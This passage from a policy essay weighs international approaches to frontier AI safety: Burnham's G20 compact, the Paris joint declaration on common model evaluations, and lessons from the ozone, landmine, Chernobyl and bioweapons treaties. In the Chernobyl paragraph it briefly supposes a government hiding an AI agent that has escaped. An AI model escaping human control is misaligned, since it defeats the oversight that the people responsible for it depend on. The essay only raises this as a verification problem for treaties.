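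Supporters could reply that governments can strengthen a weak treaty later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying it, but governments added binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of those chemicals, much as a few companies build frontier models. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, and nobody has a substitute that does the work of a frontier model without its dangerous abilities.

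Burnham hopes to reach the large powers through a smaller forum, the G20. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. One of his four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 includes nearly all the countries with frontier developers, but also the governments most likely to remove that guardrail. Burnham has not said what Britain would do if they removed it.

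A coalition can start without them, as France showed on 9 November. The signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) include six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering the risks of cyber, biological and chemical misuse and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier for one country to use another's tests.

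The declaration includes a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. But the national authorities set or recognise those standards, so a company has nothing to comply with where they have not done so. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

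Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the declaration itself, but argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The members could write the same tests into their own laws as a condition of sale, but a developer could then withhold its best model from them, and most of them have no equivalent model of their own.

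A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies escape this dependence by pooling their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. That would give the coalition more bargaining power, but it would also add another competitor with its own reasons to resist strict tests.

The treaty against anti-personnel landmines shows that a coalition can agree on binding rules without the major powers, but can lose members that feel threatened by a country outside it. Canada and others negotiated the treaty outside the consensus talks in Geneva and finished it in 1997. It eventually gained more than 160 parties, but not the United States, Russia or China. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September Call, have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A coalition that limits its own AI developers could come under similar pressure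 if its members believed that a hostile neighbour had gained an advantage.

Narrow agreements require less of each government. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention requiring early warning of accidents whose radiation could harm another country. This is an encouraging precedent for the channel between Washington and Beijing, and for the incident reports that the September signatories want. However, Swedish monitors detected the Chernobyl radiation before Moscow admitted the accident, whereas neighbouring countries may have nothing to measure if a government hides an escaped AI agent.

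Biological weapons are the most promising subject for a narrow agreement, because almost no government wants terrorists to have them. Even Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the existing ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. That ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

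The objection to starting with biology is that it would not make verification much easier. To test whether a general-purpose model can help with a pathogen, evaluators need the same access to the secret model as they would to test it for cyberattacks. An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating a later step, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. Inspectors could check this screening without seeing any model's weights, but it would not address cyberattacks or loss of control.
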